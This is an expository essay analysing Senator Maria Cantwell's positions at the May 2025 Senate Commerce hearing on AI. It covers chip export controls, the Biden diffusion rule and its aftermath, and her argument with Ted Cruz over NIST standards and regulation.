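# Maria Cantwell's Position at the Senate Commerce Hearing on AI of 8 May 2025

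## The hearing of 8 May 2025 and Cantwell's opening statement

Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, was the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in May 2025. On 8 May the committee spent three hours asking four technology executives how the United States could stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence. Cantwell argued for selling American AI chips widely to allies with checks to keep them out of China, adopting technical standards through a federal agency, and passing AI bills that had stalled in 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official transcript, is the main source for what she and the others said. It also contains senators' written follow-up questions and the witnesses' answers.

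The committee handles bills on communications, transport, consumer protection and much of federal science policy, so an AI bill in the Senate is likely to pass through it. Its chair comes from the majority party, calls the hearings and decides which bills the members vote on. The ranking member, who has none of these powers, speaks second, directs the minority's staff, questions witnesses and tries to win the chair's cooperation. Cantwell had chaired the committee until January 2025, when Republicans took control of the Senate and Ted Cruz of Texas succeeded her. She therefore needed Cruz to schedule anything she asked for on 8 May.

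Much of the day's argument concerned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), voluntary standards and export controls. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards with industry. A voluntary standard is an agreed specification or test method that companies are not legally required to follow. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence to export them.

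The witnesses came from different parts of the industry. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which sells access to ChatGPT and the models behind it; he said more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Lisa Su runs Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which designs processors and specialised AI chips that other firms manufacture. Michael Intrator runs CoreWeave, which fills data centres with AI chips and rents out the computing power. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had more than 250,000 graphics processors in 32 data centres. Brad Smith is president of Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and software, including Copilot, an AI assistant that relies heavily on OpenAI's models. The four companies were also one another's customers and suppliers. CoreWeave, for example, had a contract worth nearly $12 billion to provide OpenAI with computing. No academic, consumer group or government official testified,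 so agreement among the four is good evidence of what their companies wanted but weaker evidence that the policy was sound.

Competition with China framed the hearing. In January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had released a model that came close to the best American ones, and Intrator recalled how the news spread through the financial markets. When Cruz asked who was winning, the witnesses put America ahead, but Altman thought the lead was "not a huge amount of time" and Smith called it a close race. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, recalled that Altman's 2023 testimony dealt largely with safety and that he had then proposed a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. This time she found the senators deferential and safety nearly absent from what he said, although his written statement did warn that advanced AI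 would bring new risks. Brown (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*, described senators of both parties as united in wanting the United States to stay dominant.

### Cruz's opening statement

Cruz spoke first and offered Congress a choice between America's history of "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command and control policies of Europe". His model was the internet of the 1990s. Congress deregulated through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, President Clinton pursued trade agreements that protected American technology abroad, and in 1998 Congress barred new taxes on the internet so that state laws would not break up online commerce. (Cruz said the tax moratorium was for ten years, but Congress first set it at three and then extended it.) He credited these decisions with five straight years of record growth in productivity and investment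 by 2000.

Cruz cited Europe as a warning. He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American economy was now more than 50 percent larger. European firms received 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of the American share. These figures support his argument less than he suggested, because he attributed nearly all of the gap between the economies to technology and the shale boom together, and light regulation of the internet cannot explain the shale boom.

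Cruz then said that President Biden's executive order on AI had portrayed the technology as "dangerous and opaque", laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications, and encouraged state legislatures to do the same. Some of his Senate colleagues, he said, now wanted a friendlier version, with tests for discrimination and government "guidance documents" on best practice. He found these "seemingly something out of Orwell" and thought the many companies that supported them foolish. His objection covered non-binding guidance as well as mandatory rules, and he warned against regulation of "even the supposedly benign kind".

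Cruz instead promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, which usually means a scheme that lets companies try out products under relaxed rules for a limited time. He said it would remove barriers to adoption, prevent "needless state overregulation" and let the AI supply chain grow quickly inside the United States, but he did not explain how it would work.

### Cantwell's opening statement

Cantwell did not dispute that there was a race, and she said twice, "I am all for winning." But she thought government would have to do most of what winning required.

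She began by naming computing power, algorithms and data as the ingredients of AI. Altman later named the same three as essential to making the best models. In her view, continued investment in the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, would help with all three. She praised the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises domestic chip-making and supports research, for bringing part of the supply chain back to the United States. She cited a $10 million grant to the University of Washington for chip design as an example of what should continue.

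Cantwell then turned from chips to the power they consume, which she said could account for "up to" 12 percent of electricity demand in the very near future. The figure comes from a December 2024 report by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Intrator cited in his written statement. Data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and the laboratory projected that they would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028, so her statement was accurate but used the top of a wide range. She was proud that Microsoft had agreed to buy power from Helion, a fusion company in Everett, Washington, whose plant was still under development. Altman had backed Helion, which may explain why she counted him, the head of a San Francisco company, as a credit to the Pacific Northwest. She also endorsed Smith's call for more electricians. He estimated that the country would have to recruit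 and train half a million of them over a decade, and he thought the shortage of skilled workers was perhaps the biggest single obstacle to building data centres.

The middle of the statement dealt with exports. Cantwell wanted American chips sold very broadly, to buyers who would keep them from China, allow verification and admit American cloud companies to their markets. Export controls, she added, "are not a trade strategy". She feared "another Huawei", referring to the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment whose products spread through many countries' networks before Washington pressed for their removal. In the same passage she said, "We are going to move fast because we are going to set standards." This was her clearest answer to Cruz, though she probably did not intend it as one. Cruz saw rules as slowing an industry down, while Cantwell thought that shared technical rules would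 speed it up if Americans wrote them.

She ended by discussing seven AI bills that had cleared the committee in 2024 but died at the end of the session, in part, she suggested, because Cruz had not been ready to negotiate. She quoted the economist Paul Romer on collaboration as the next phase of innovation and urged her colleagues, "let us do this now".

Cantwell and Cruz were closer on foreign policy than their tone suggests. Both wanted allies to buy American, and both had urged the Biden administration not to adopt its worldwide controls on AI chips. Even Cruz's account of the 1990s included a president negotiating treaties. On domestic policy, they differed over how much the government should pay for and organise research, training, power supply and common standards. The witnesses saw no need to choose between the two senators' priorities, and Smith's opening remarks credited Cruz on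 innovation and faster adoption and Cantwell on support for universities and basic research.

### What she meant by "open"

In the official record, Cantwell introduced Altman and Smith as representatives of "an OpenAI approach" and closed by hoping that "our OpenAI standard" would win the day, which reads as if she were endorsing one company's product in front of its chief executive. The transcript from her own office, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership in AI Technology and Exports*, instead has "open AI approach" and "open AI standard".

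"Open AI" and "OpenAI" sound identical, so whoever typed the words had to choose between them. Cantwell's office had a reason to prefer "open AI", the harmless version, and it edited her remarks elsewhere, only sometimes marking the change with brackets. But Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, published an independent text the next day that also has "open AI" in both places. The official record is also unreliable on technical words. It has Altman praising models "like, 2003", almost certainly OpenAI's o3, and calling for a protocol as important as "HTP", presumably the web's HTTP. Cantwell's next sentence shows that she meant the adjective "open". She explained the phrase as winning against China "and a closed system" with an architecture that "is open", which would make no sense if she were naming the company.

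It is harder to tell what "open" described. In AI, the word most often refers to release. Anyone can download, run and alter an openly released model, while a closed one stays on its developer's servers and outsiders reach it through an app or a paid connection. By that definition, Cantwell had it nearly backwards, since OpenAI's leading models were closed and its Chinese rival DeepSeek had released its model openly. Altman partly conceded this. When Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, worried that developers in poorer countries would build on free Chinese models, Altman replied that OpenAI "can do more to help here" and promised an open model that summer. The company released two in August 2025.

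In her written statement, Su used "open" differently, to describe ecosystems in which hardware, software and models from different vendors work together, so that no customer depends on a single supplier. This sense fits Cantwell's talk of an "architecture" much better, as well as her interest in standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release that day, *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, uses the word in a looser political sense when it refers to an "open and transparent AI future", and in her questions Cantwell warned against buying from suppliers with a government back door. She most likely meant systems that work with other people's products, come from democracies and are not under hidden control. However, she never defined the word, and a listener who took it in its usual technical sense would have been misled about which country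 was then giving its models away.

Near the end, Cruz asked each witness how big a deal DeepSeek had been. "Not a huge deal," said Altman. He acknowledged that DeepSeek had made a good open-source model and that its app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads, but said he would worry only if the app seemed likely to become the one people used by default. Su placed it "somewhere in between" and thought its open-source nature was probably among its most influential features, because it showed how much could be done with open source. Both answers fitted the speakers' businesses, since Altman's company competes with DeepSeek's app and Su's company, AMD, sells itself as the open alternative to its larger rival Nvidia. Intrator called the release a starting gun for the wider public. Smith agreed with Su and was struck that DeepSeek had a staff of about 200, almost all of them four years or less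 out of university.

Smith had earlier given a practical example of why openness matters. Microsoft barred its employees from using the DeepSeek app because data could flow back to China. But because DeepSeek had published the model, Microsoft could examine it and change it to remove what Smith called harmful side effects.

### What she asked in writing

After the hearing Cantwell sent 35 written questions, eight each to Altman, Su and Intrator and eleven to Smith. They cover many topics she had not raised at the hearing and are much more pointed about research funding. At the hearing she had said only that continued investment in the NSF would help, while other Democrats attacked the Trump administration's cuts. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois called them self-sabotage. In her written questions Cantwell criticized "ill-conceived cuts that are not data driven" and asked Altman, Su and Intrator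 how reduced funding would affect their search for talent and American competitiveness.

None of the three criticised the cuts. Altman answered that NSF programmes widen the pool of researchers, including many whom OpenAI had hired, but did not say what effect losing the programmes would have. Intrator praised an NSF training scheme. Su supported continued funding and came closest to describing a consequence, writing that private companies would have to make up the difference where federal money for university research fell. Smith gave the bluntest reply in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, in answer to Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who had asked him why federal research support still mattered. Smith wrote that cuts to basic research "risk delaying or even derailing" American progress in AI. Cantwell had not asked Smith her questions about the cuts.

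She pressed Altman and Smith for their energy plans, citing an estimate that the world's data centres would use more than 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, over double the current amount. Altman wrote about efficiency and what AI might do for energy research but gave no figures. Smith cited contracts for 34 gigawatts of renewable capacity worldwide, 835 megawatts from a nuclear plant due to enter service by 2028, and the fusion agreement with Helion. Both men wanted federal help for fusion, and Smith specifically asked for shared costs and regulation designed around fusion.

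Cantwell did not mention privacy in her spoken opening remarks, although she had helped draft a national privacy law in 2024. She later asked only Smith whether "bright lines" on the use of consumer data would encourage innovation, and whether Microsoft would work with her on a federal statute. He said yes to both and noted that the company had been asking for such a law since 2005. He argued that people are more willing to let companies use their data when they trust that it will be protected, and cited an industry estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. Cruz had also complained about differing state rules, but in arguing for less regulation.

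She also asked Smith about immigration, another subject she had left out of her spoken remarks. He replied that visa delays and a green card backlog often forced graduates of American universities to leave the country. She asked him and Altman about deepfakes and the government's testing of AI models, and asked Su and Intrator how tariffs would affect their supply chains.

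## Export controls: selling to allies while keeping chips from China

Cantwell's questions about tariffs were part of a longer argument over who should be able to buy American AI chips. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips worldwide and capped sales to many countries. Cantwell and Cruz had both asked President Biden to hold back. By 8 May President Trump had confirmed that he planned to rescind the rule, so the hearing's discussion of exports centered on what should replace it.

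### How the AI diffusion rule worked

Earlier controls had targeted China and a few dozen other countries. Officials feared that Chinese buyers were still getting the chips through diversion (the transfer of exported chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them) or by renting time on them in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department therefore required a licence to export the most advanced chips almost anywhere, but relaxed this requirement for countries and companies it trusted.

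The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first held 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, which faced no national cap. Critics complained in the Office of Senator Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* that even these allies had to comply with burdensome and changing federal regulations. The third tier held China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could buy almost nothing. The second held everyone else. Smith put that group at 120 countries, including Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and Singapore. A letter from the Office of Representative McCormick put it at more than 150, some of them members of NATO or the European Union.

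The caps applied to this middle group. Through 2027, a second-tier country could import computing power equal to about 50,000 of the leading chips at the time, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the total, which exempted most universities and hospitals. A single company, CoreWeave, was already running about five times as many graphics processors as the basic cap allowed, though not all were top models.

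A company could avoid the national cap by meeting security conditions. Shortly before the rule was published, Data Center Dynamics reported that designated American technology firms would be able to offer AI through their cloud services abroad without a licence, provided they met reporting requirements designed to keep the chips from Chinese organisations. The final rule also set standards for the physical security and cybersecurity of their data centres. Approved companies still faced limits. An American one had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any single second-tier country, so Microsoft could have to stop building in Poland even if it met every security requirement.

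The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Cantwell did not discuss this restriction at the hearing.

### The letter of 19 December 2024

Cantwell and Cruz wrote to Biden after the press had described the draft rule but before the government had published it. They complained that nobody had consulted Congress or given companies a chance to explain the likely consequences, according to *Senators urge Biden to reconsider AI chip export limit* (2024), an Investing.com summary. They objected to arbitrary caps and predicted that foreign buyers would turn to Huawei, whose AI chips are weaker than the best American models.

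Grant wrote in *Cantwell, Cruz*, a commentary for the Lexington Institute, that the two senators asked the administration to slow down and let the affected companies review the restrictions first. They also argued that secure telecommunications, space exploration and quantum computing depend on a healthy American chip industry, which needs foreign sales. Semafor quoted their phrase "draconian restrictions" and noted that the rule had supporters and opponents in both parties.

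The administration did not give Cantwell and Cruz the consultation they wanted. On the day the rule came out, the National Foreign Trade Council and other trade groups protested that the government had neither published a proposed version for comment nor consulted industry and academia (NFTC 2025). Cantwell and Cruz's letter is good evidence that she opposed national caps as a method, but they wrote it before the rule was published, so it cannot show what she thought of the final numbers or of the exemptions for companies that met the security conditions.

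At the hearing, Cantwell described the letter she and Cruz had sent to Biden so loosely that she seemed to have asked for the opposite of what it said. In the official transcript, she says that they "needed a broader support for export controls". Her office's version adds words in brackets to say that the senators had wanted broader consultation with the private sector and allies to ensure that support, which is much closer to the letter.

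### Her conditions, and the Malaysian example

Cantwell's alternative, set out in her opening statement, was to sell chips widely on condition that buyers kept them from China, allowed verification and let in American cloud companies. The verification condition ("making sure that we can verify on that") appears only in the official transcript. Her office cut it, probably to tidy a tangled sentence rather than to drop the demand, since she returned to monitoring in her questions.

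Cantwell used Malaysia, a second-tier country under the Biden rule, to show how the arrangement might work. An American firm would sell advanced chips to Malaysia, and the Malaysian government would certify that none of them were going on to China. The United States would have some way of making sure that this was, in her words, "understood and monitored". Malaysia would also let American cloud companies do business there, so that it could not buy chips from AMD while shutting out Microsoft or CoreWeave.

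Cantwell was asking for enforceable conditions on wider sales, and the example did not tighten the limits on what an ally could buy. If Malaysia had met those conditions, it would have been better off than under the diffusion rule, which capped its chip imports regardless of compliance.

Monitoring is the difficult part, and Cantwell did not say who would do it. Malaysia's government would have a reason to be lenient when certifying compliance, because losing access to chips would hurt its own data centres. American inspectors would need the right to enter private buildings abroad and enough staff to inspect them.

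The sellers could do some of the checking. Su told Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, in writing that AMD reviews every order for compliance and screens its customers, and that the government needs enough resources to monitor compliance. But Blumenthal (2024), writing to the Commerce Secretary on behalf of a Senate investigations subcommittee, reported that lax compliance had become typical across the chip industry. The subcommittee had earlier detailed gaps in the compliance programmes of four large chipmakers, including AMD. That inquiry began after American chips were found in Russian weapons. Most of those chips were far simpler than AI chips, so the findings are more a warning about company self-policing in general than a measure of how many AI chips evade export controls.

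Cantwell did not name a penalty either. Malaysia might lose future shipments, or the data centre's operator might pay a fine, but without a known penalty the certificate would be little more than a promise. She also did not clearly address the case in which the chips stay where they are and a Chinese customer uses them over the internet. Smith did address it, telling Cruz that controls should keep the Chinese military from using advanced chips or models "regardless of the country" where the data centre is located.

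She had only a few minutes for questions, too little time to work out the details of a regulation. Her written questions allowed more space for detail, but she used them to ask Smith how the Commerce Department could best support AI exports and where it should focus, and did not return to inspections. Smith did not name any target countries in his reply.

### Would buyers turn to China?

Cantwell wanted to move fast because she feared a repeat of Huawei's success in telecommunications. Smith told that history at more length in his written statement. American and European companies such as Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia had built the early products and defined the international standards. Huawei then invested in its own technology, and the Chinese government subsidised its sales, especially in developing countries. Huawei's equipment became the backbone of many national networks. Smith thought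 China was trying the same thing with AI by offering poorer countries subsidised chips and promising to build them data centres.

The comparison with Huawei's telecommunications equipment is persuasive that countries tend to keep the supplier they first choose, since changing later is expensive. It is weaker on whether China could supply the world with chips in 2025, because Huawei's equipment was plentiful and good enough, whereas Smith himself called China's chips "scarce". Su answered in her written statement that the alternatives "may be less advanced today but will mature over time". If she is right, a cap does little harm at first and more each year, as Chinese chips improve and the buyers turned away by the cap commit to them.

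Intrator made a similar point when Cantwell asked him about Malaysia. He said countries want AI and, if they cannot get American technology, will take something worse rather than go without. He did not discuss certification. Su wanted allies "in the very broadest sense" to get American technology with appropriate controls, and said of access and control, "I think you can do both." She also expected those countries to welcome American companies, which would make Cantwell's market-access condition easy to meet.

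Smith came closest to proposing a replacement for the rule. He wanted to keep its security standards and drop its numerical caps. He told Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, that the caps had signalled to 120 countries that they could not necessarily count on American supply, and that no government would build critical infrastructure that depended on a supplier it might lose. Under his proposal, even the most advanced chips could go abroad if a trusted provider ran the data centre, met physical and cybersecurity standards, guarded against diversion and blocked certain uses, such as designing a biological weapon. He drew the same distinction between standards and caps in his written answer to Cantwell, saying the rule's security guardrails "point in a sensible direction".

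This is the most fully developed version of what Cantwell was asking for, but it also suits Microsoft. The company was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries and would easily qualify as a trusted provider, while a smaller rival might struggle to pay for the same safeguards. No witness asked for unrestricted exports. When Cruz mentioned Nvidia's argument that American chips should be everywhere, even in China, and asked what should replace the rule, Altman and Su both said some restrictions were necessary. Altman wanted to build OpenAI's largest data centres and train its models in the United States, and to put centres that only run the finished models in partner countries. Intrator complained that industry had not been involved enough in writing the rule.

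### The "tech NATO" and tariffs

Cantwell also said she supported a "tech NATO" to guide countries that might be tempted to buy Chinese equipment. The "five most sophisticated democracies and tech nations" would set common rules and tell everyone else whom to buy from. The main rule would be to avoid any supplier with a government back door, meaning hidden access for a state. She did not name the five countries or say whether others could join.

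Intrator called her aims excellent but doubted that the group's advice would have much influence. He said that countries outside the five would still want AI and would "proceed with what they can proceed with". A warning about the alternative will do little to sway a country that cannot get or afford the recommended product. The "tech NATO" therefore depended on the wide sales she was also asking for.

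Cantwell's approach also depended on goodwill from allies, and she objected to Trump's tariffs because they fell on allies as well as China. She said she was "not so hot" on the tariffs because "we are not building the alliances," and that the United States was making enemies instead.

Cantwell also said that export controls "are not a trade strategy", and she did not want the president to treat them as a "back pocket issue" to use in trade negotiations. She gave no reason, but a good one is that allies have to enforce these controls too, and are more likely to do so if they believe the purpose is security. If a president offers to lift a control in exchange for lower tariffs on American goods, other governments will reasonably conclude that the control was never essential.

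Her own third condition is hard to reconcile with this. Making Malaysia admit American cloud companies before it can buy chips is a trade demand, and has little to do with keeping chips out of China (unless American operators are thought easier to monitor, which she did not argue). The best defence is that she wanted fixed terms that every buyer would know in advance, rather than terms a president improvised in a negotiation, but the condition would still use export policy to open markets.

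Cantwell's written questions to Intrator began by warning that high tariffs and "overreaching export controls", especially if poorly coordinated with companies and allies, could disrupt supply chains and make data centres, chips and power plants more expensive. She did not explain how controls on sales abroad would raise costs at home. One possible route is retaliation, which Intrator had mentioned in his written statement as a risk of badly designed controls.

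Neither Intrator nor Su attacked the tariffs. Intrator replied that volatile supply chains could raise costs or delay projects, and hoped that talks with trading partners would bring certainty, but he expected no delays in CoreWeave's own construction. Su was asked directly about the higher costs from tariffs. She wrote that building chip factories in America takes years and that making every chip in one place was not viable. Her answer can be read as a polite case against cutting off foreign suppliers, but it did not mention tariffs.

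### The case for the rule

Some members of both parties disagreed with Cantwell and Cruz about the rule. On 2 January 2025, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, who led the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with it. They wanted it to strictly prohibit business with entities tied to the Chinese Communist Party, which they said used advanced AI to build up China's military and hack the United States.

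Unlike Smith's proposal, caps limit diversion even when inspection fails. If Malaysia may import only 50,000 chips, no more than 50,000 can be diverted, however careless the officials who sign the certificates. Without a cap, limiting diversion depends on the monitoring that Cantwell left undefined. But caps also restrict honest buyers, not just smugglers.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, took a middle position on 31 July 2025, after the administration had abandoned the rule. They conceded that critics had "rightfully" called it complicated and burdensome, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*. But they wanted a replacement that kept "robust" guardrails on data centres abroad and encouraged companies to keep most of their computing infrastructure for leading models in the United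 States. Their position on guardrails was close to Smith's and Cantwell's. Their request to keep most infrastructure at home goes further than anything Cantwell said about exports, because even a perfectly secure data centre in Abu Dhabi moves some computing power, and some influence over AI, out of the United States.

### Chip sales after the rule

Companies were due to start complying with the diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Freifeld reported in *US lawmakers urge White House to ditch Biden’s AI chip rule* that seven Republican senators had asked the Commerce Department in April to scrap it before then. On 13 May, five days after the hearing, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. This met the senators' objection to the caps, but the department had no replacement ready, and Warren and Rounds were still asking for one at the end of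 July.

The administration instead made decisions country by country. During Trump's visit to the Gulf that month, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, agreed to buy chips from Nvidia and AMD. In November the Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. This resembled the conditional sales Cantwell had described, but the terms were negotiated for two companies rather than set as a common standard for all buyers.

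In written questions after the hearing, Schatz asked Altman why the Emirates were a trustworthy partner and what would make OpenAI reconsider. Altman praised the country's years of planning and argued that American companies should take part. He referred to American security standards and OpenAI's own usage policies, but did not name anything the Emirates could do that would end the cooperation.

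Sales to China itself were more contentious. In the summer of 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay under earlier limits. On 8 December Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the government. Chinese customers would be able to lawfully buy an unmodified chip from that Nvidia line for the first time, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*.

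Eight Democratic senators, including Commerce Committee members Schatz and Kim, called the decision "a colossal economic and national security failure" in the Office of Senator Slotkin's *Slotkin, Colleagues, Voice Opposition to President Trump’s Authorization to Sell NVIDIA H200*. Cantwell did not join the statement, but that is not evidence that she approved of the decision. At the hearing, she had wanted to keep chips sold to allies from reaching China, but had not discussed what China might be allowed to buy directly.

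In a January 2026 letter, Representative Amo's office argued that the payment gave the government a "perverse incentive" to approve more chips than national security allowed. Cantwell had raised a similar worry about bargaining with export controls, but she was talking about trade negotiations, not a share of the revenue.

It was also unclear how many H200s China would take. MeriTalk noted that after the summer approval, Chinese authorities had warned companies against buying American chips. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reports that by 16 March 2026 Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had reviewed a first H200 export licence and objected to it. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that no H200 had been exported to China. The Office of Senator Coons'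 *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026) describes a letter in which Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked Lutnick for a clearer account. The two accounts could both be true, because a licence permits a sale but doesn't require one.

By the summer of 2026, one dispute over enforcement concerned the factories that make the chips. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter of 17 July to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, about loopholes that opened when his department dropped the diffusion rule. One that was still open involved a separate rule requiring chip manufacturers to check whom they are really producing advanced chips for. The letter cited recent reporting that advanced chips might be reaching China through this loophole, though nobody knew how many. Kessler had testified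 that a manufacturer supplying a Chinese front company would be committing a violation. But a certificate from Malaysia, even an accurate one, would not catch chips that went from the factory to a front company without passing through Malaysia.

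## NIST standards and Cruz's case for light regulation

Cantwell said in her opening statement that the United States would move fast by setting standards. When she questioned the witnesses, she first asked for a yes or no answer to "Do we need NIST to set standards?" Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman answered, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

### Cantwell's argument from the internet

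Cantwell compared AI with electricity but did not develop the comparison. The usual argument is that electric power spread faster once companies agreed on voltages and plugs, because a lamp from one maker then worked on another firm's supply. She said more about the internet, citing HTTP and HTML, the rules for sending and laying out web pages, and TCP/IP, the rules for passing data between computers. A company that follows TCP/IP can exchange data with every other network that does, without a separate arrangement with each owner. She said that settling such rules had let people move faster, and she wanted NIST to help do the same for AI. She called this "code for code", by which she probably meant something like a building code for software.

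Smith shared Cantwell's aim but corrected her account of NIST. He said other bodies often create standards that then go to NIST for adoption. Cantwell thanked him and named the IEEE, an engineers' association whose committees wrote the Wi-Fi standards, as one of many groups that do this work. In the official record, her original question was whether the witnesses needed NIST "to set" standards. Her office's transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), changes those words to "[to support development of]". The change fits Smith's correction, and "set" sounds more like a regulator's job, but three of the four witnesses said yes to the original wording.

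Smith later gave Schatz the example of C2PA, a standard developed by Microsoft and other companies. It attaches a record to an image, video or audio file that shows where the file came from and whether AI helped to make it. Intrator told Cantwell that standards give companies a common vocabulary. In a written answer to Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, he wrote that CoreWeave could not run its mixture of hardware at the scale and speed its customers need if industry groups had not defined how the parts work together. This answer supports Cantwell's claim about speed better than her analogies do, because Intrator was describing his own company's operations.

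The history of the internet supports Cantwell's argument less than she implied. A shared standard, TCP/IP, did speed up the internet's growth, and government helped to establish it. The Defense Department paid for the development of TCP/IP and switched its own network to it in 1983. But in 1988 NIST, the agency Cantwell wanted to rely on, published a standard that would require federal agencies to buy networking products that followed a rival set of protocols, OSI. Most buyers preferred TCP/IP, which already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

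### Cruz's reply and the fate of SB 1047

When Cruz questioned the witnesses, he said that "standards is often code word for regulations" and blamed stifling European standards for killing the technology industry there. He argued that state legislatures were now copying Europe, and gave the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He called the bill "overwhelmingly defeated" and said it would have created something like a Department of Motor Vehicles, which registers cars, for AI models.

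Both houses of California's legislature in fact passed SB 1047 in August 2024, by about three to one, over objections from OpenAI and others. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He did not oppose AI safety laws in general, and a year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53.

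The comparison with car registration is also inexact. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. An early version would have created a state office to receive developers' certifications, which may be what Cruz had in mind, but legislators removed it before the final votes. The bill that reached Newsom put heavy duties on developers but didn't require them to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

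Cruz's complaint about Europe applies much better to European laws on privacy and online platforms than to European technical standards. In the late 1980s European governments and phone companies agreed on GSM, a common standard for mobile phones, which spread around the world and helped make Nokia and Ericsson leading suppliers. The laws do seem to disadvantage European users. Altman told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that new OpenAI products often reach the European Union months late because of a long pre-release process, although he did not say which law was responsible.

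Cruz then asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the EU's. Prior approval means that a government body must clear a product before a company can release it. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He was also "nervous about standards being set too early", but had no objection to a government body adopting them once the industry had worked out what they should be. Su agreed. Smith warned against "these preapproval requirements", including in the states, and Intrator instead criticised a patchwork of rules. None of the four withdrew what they had told Cantwell about NIST.

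Lima-Strong summarised Altman as saying it would be disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about a slightly different requirement, government approval. When John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders using agreed standards, Altman said external testing was an important part of OpenAI's process and had caught things its own staff missed.

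Schatz spoke next and told Cruz he did not think anyone, "even on this side of the dais", was proposing European-style preapproval. He asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, though he feared policy could easily go too far, and he compared AI with an aeroplane, which passengers board without doing their own safety tests. The example was awkward because the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers.

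Schatz's remark fits what Democrats said that day. Senate negotiators have since drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Cantwell and Cruz were mostly arguing about different things. She was asking for voluntary standards, while he asked the witnesses about prior approval. Mandatory standards fall between the two, since the law requires a product to meet a specification but lets the company sell it without prior approval. American carmakers, for instance, certify their own cars against federal safety standards. SB 1047 was closer to this than to prior approval. Cruz had objected even to non-binding guidance in his opening statement, so he was using the dangers of prior approval to argue against voluntary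 standards.

He had a point about the boundary, though. Cantwell's own example of electricity shows how a voluntary standard can come to support a form of prior approval. A private association writes the National Electrical Code, which has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. Most have done so, and an inspector usually has to pass a new building's wiring before anyone can move in.

Government purchasing can have a similar effect. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as a voluntary guide, and in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information have to follow another NIST document as a condition of their Pentagon contracts.

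Lawsuits also put pressure on companies to follow a standard, even where no statute mentions it. If a product injures someone, the victim's lawyers can cite a well-known standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

State legislatures have already started to build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered companies some legal protection for following it, as did a 2025 law in Texas, Cruz's own state. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they consider national and international standards. None of these laws makes the framework compulsory, but all three give companies a reason to follow it.

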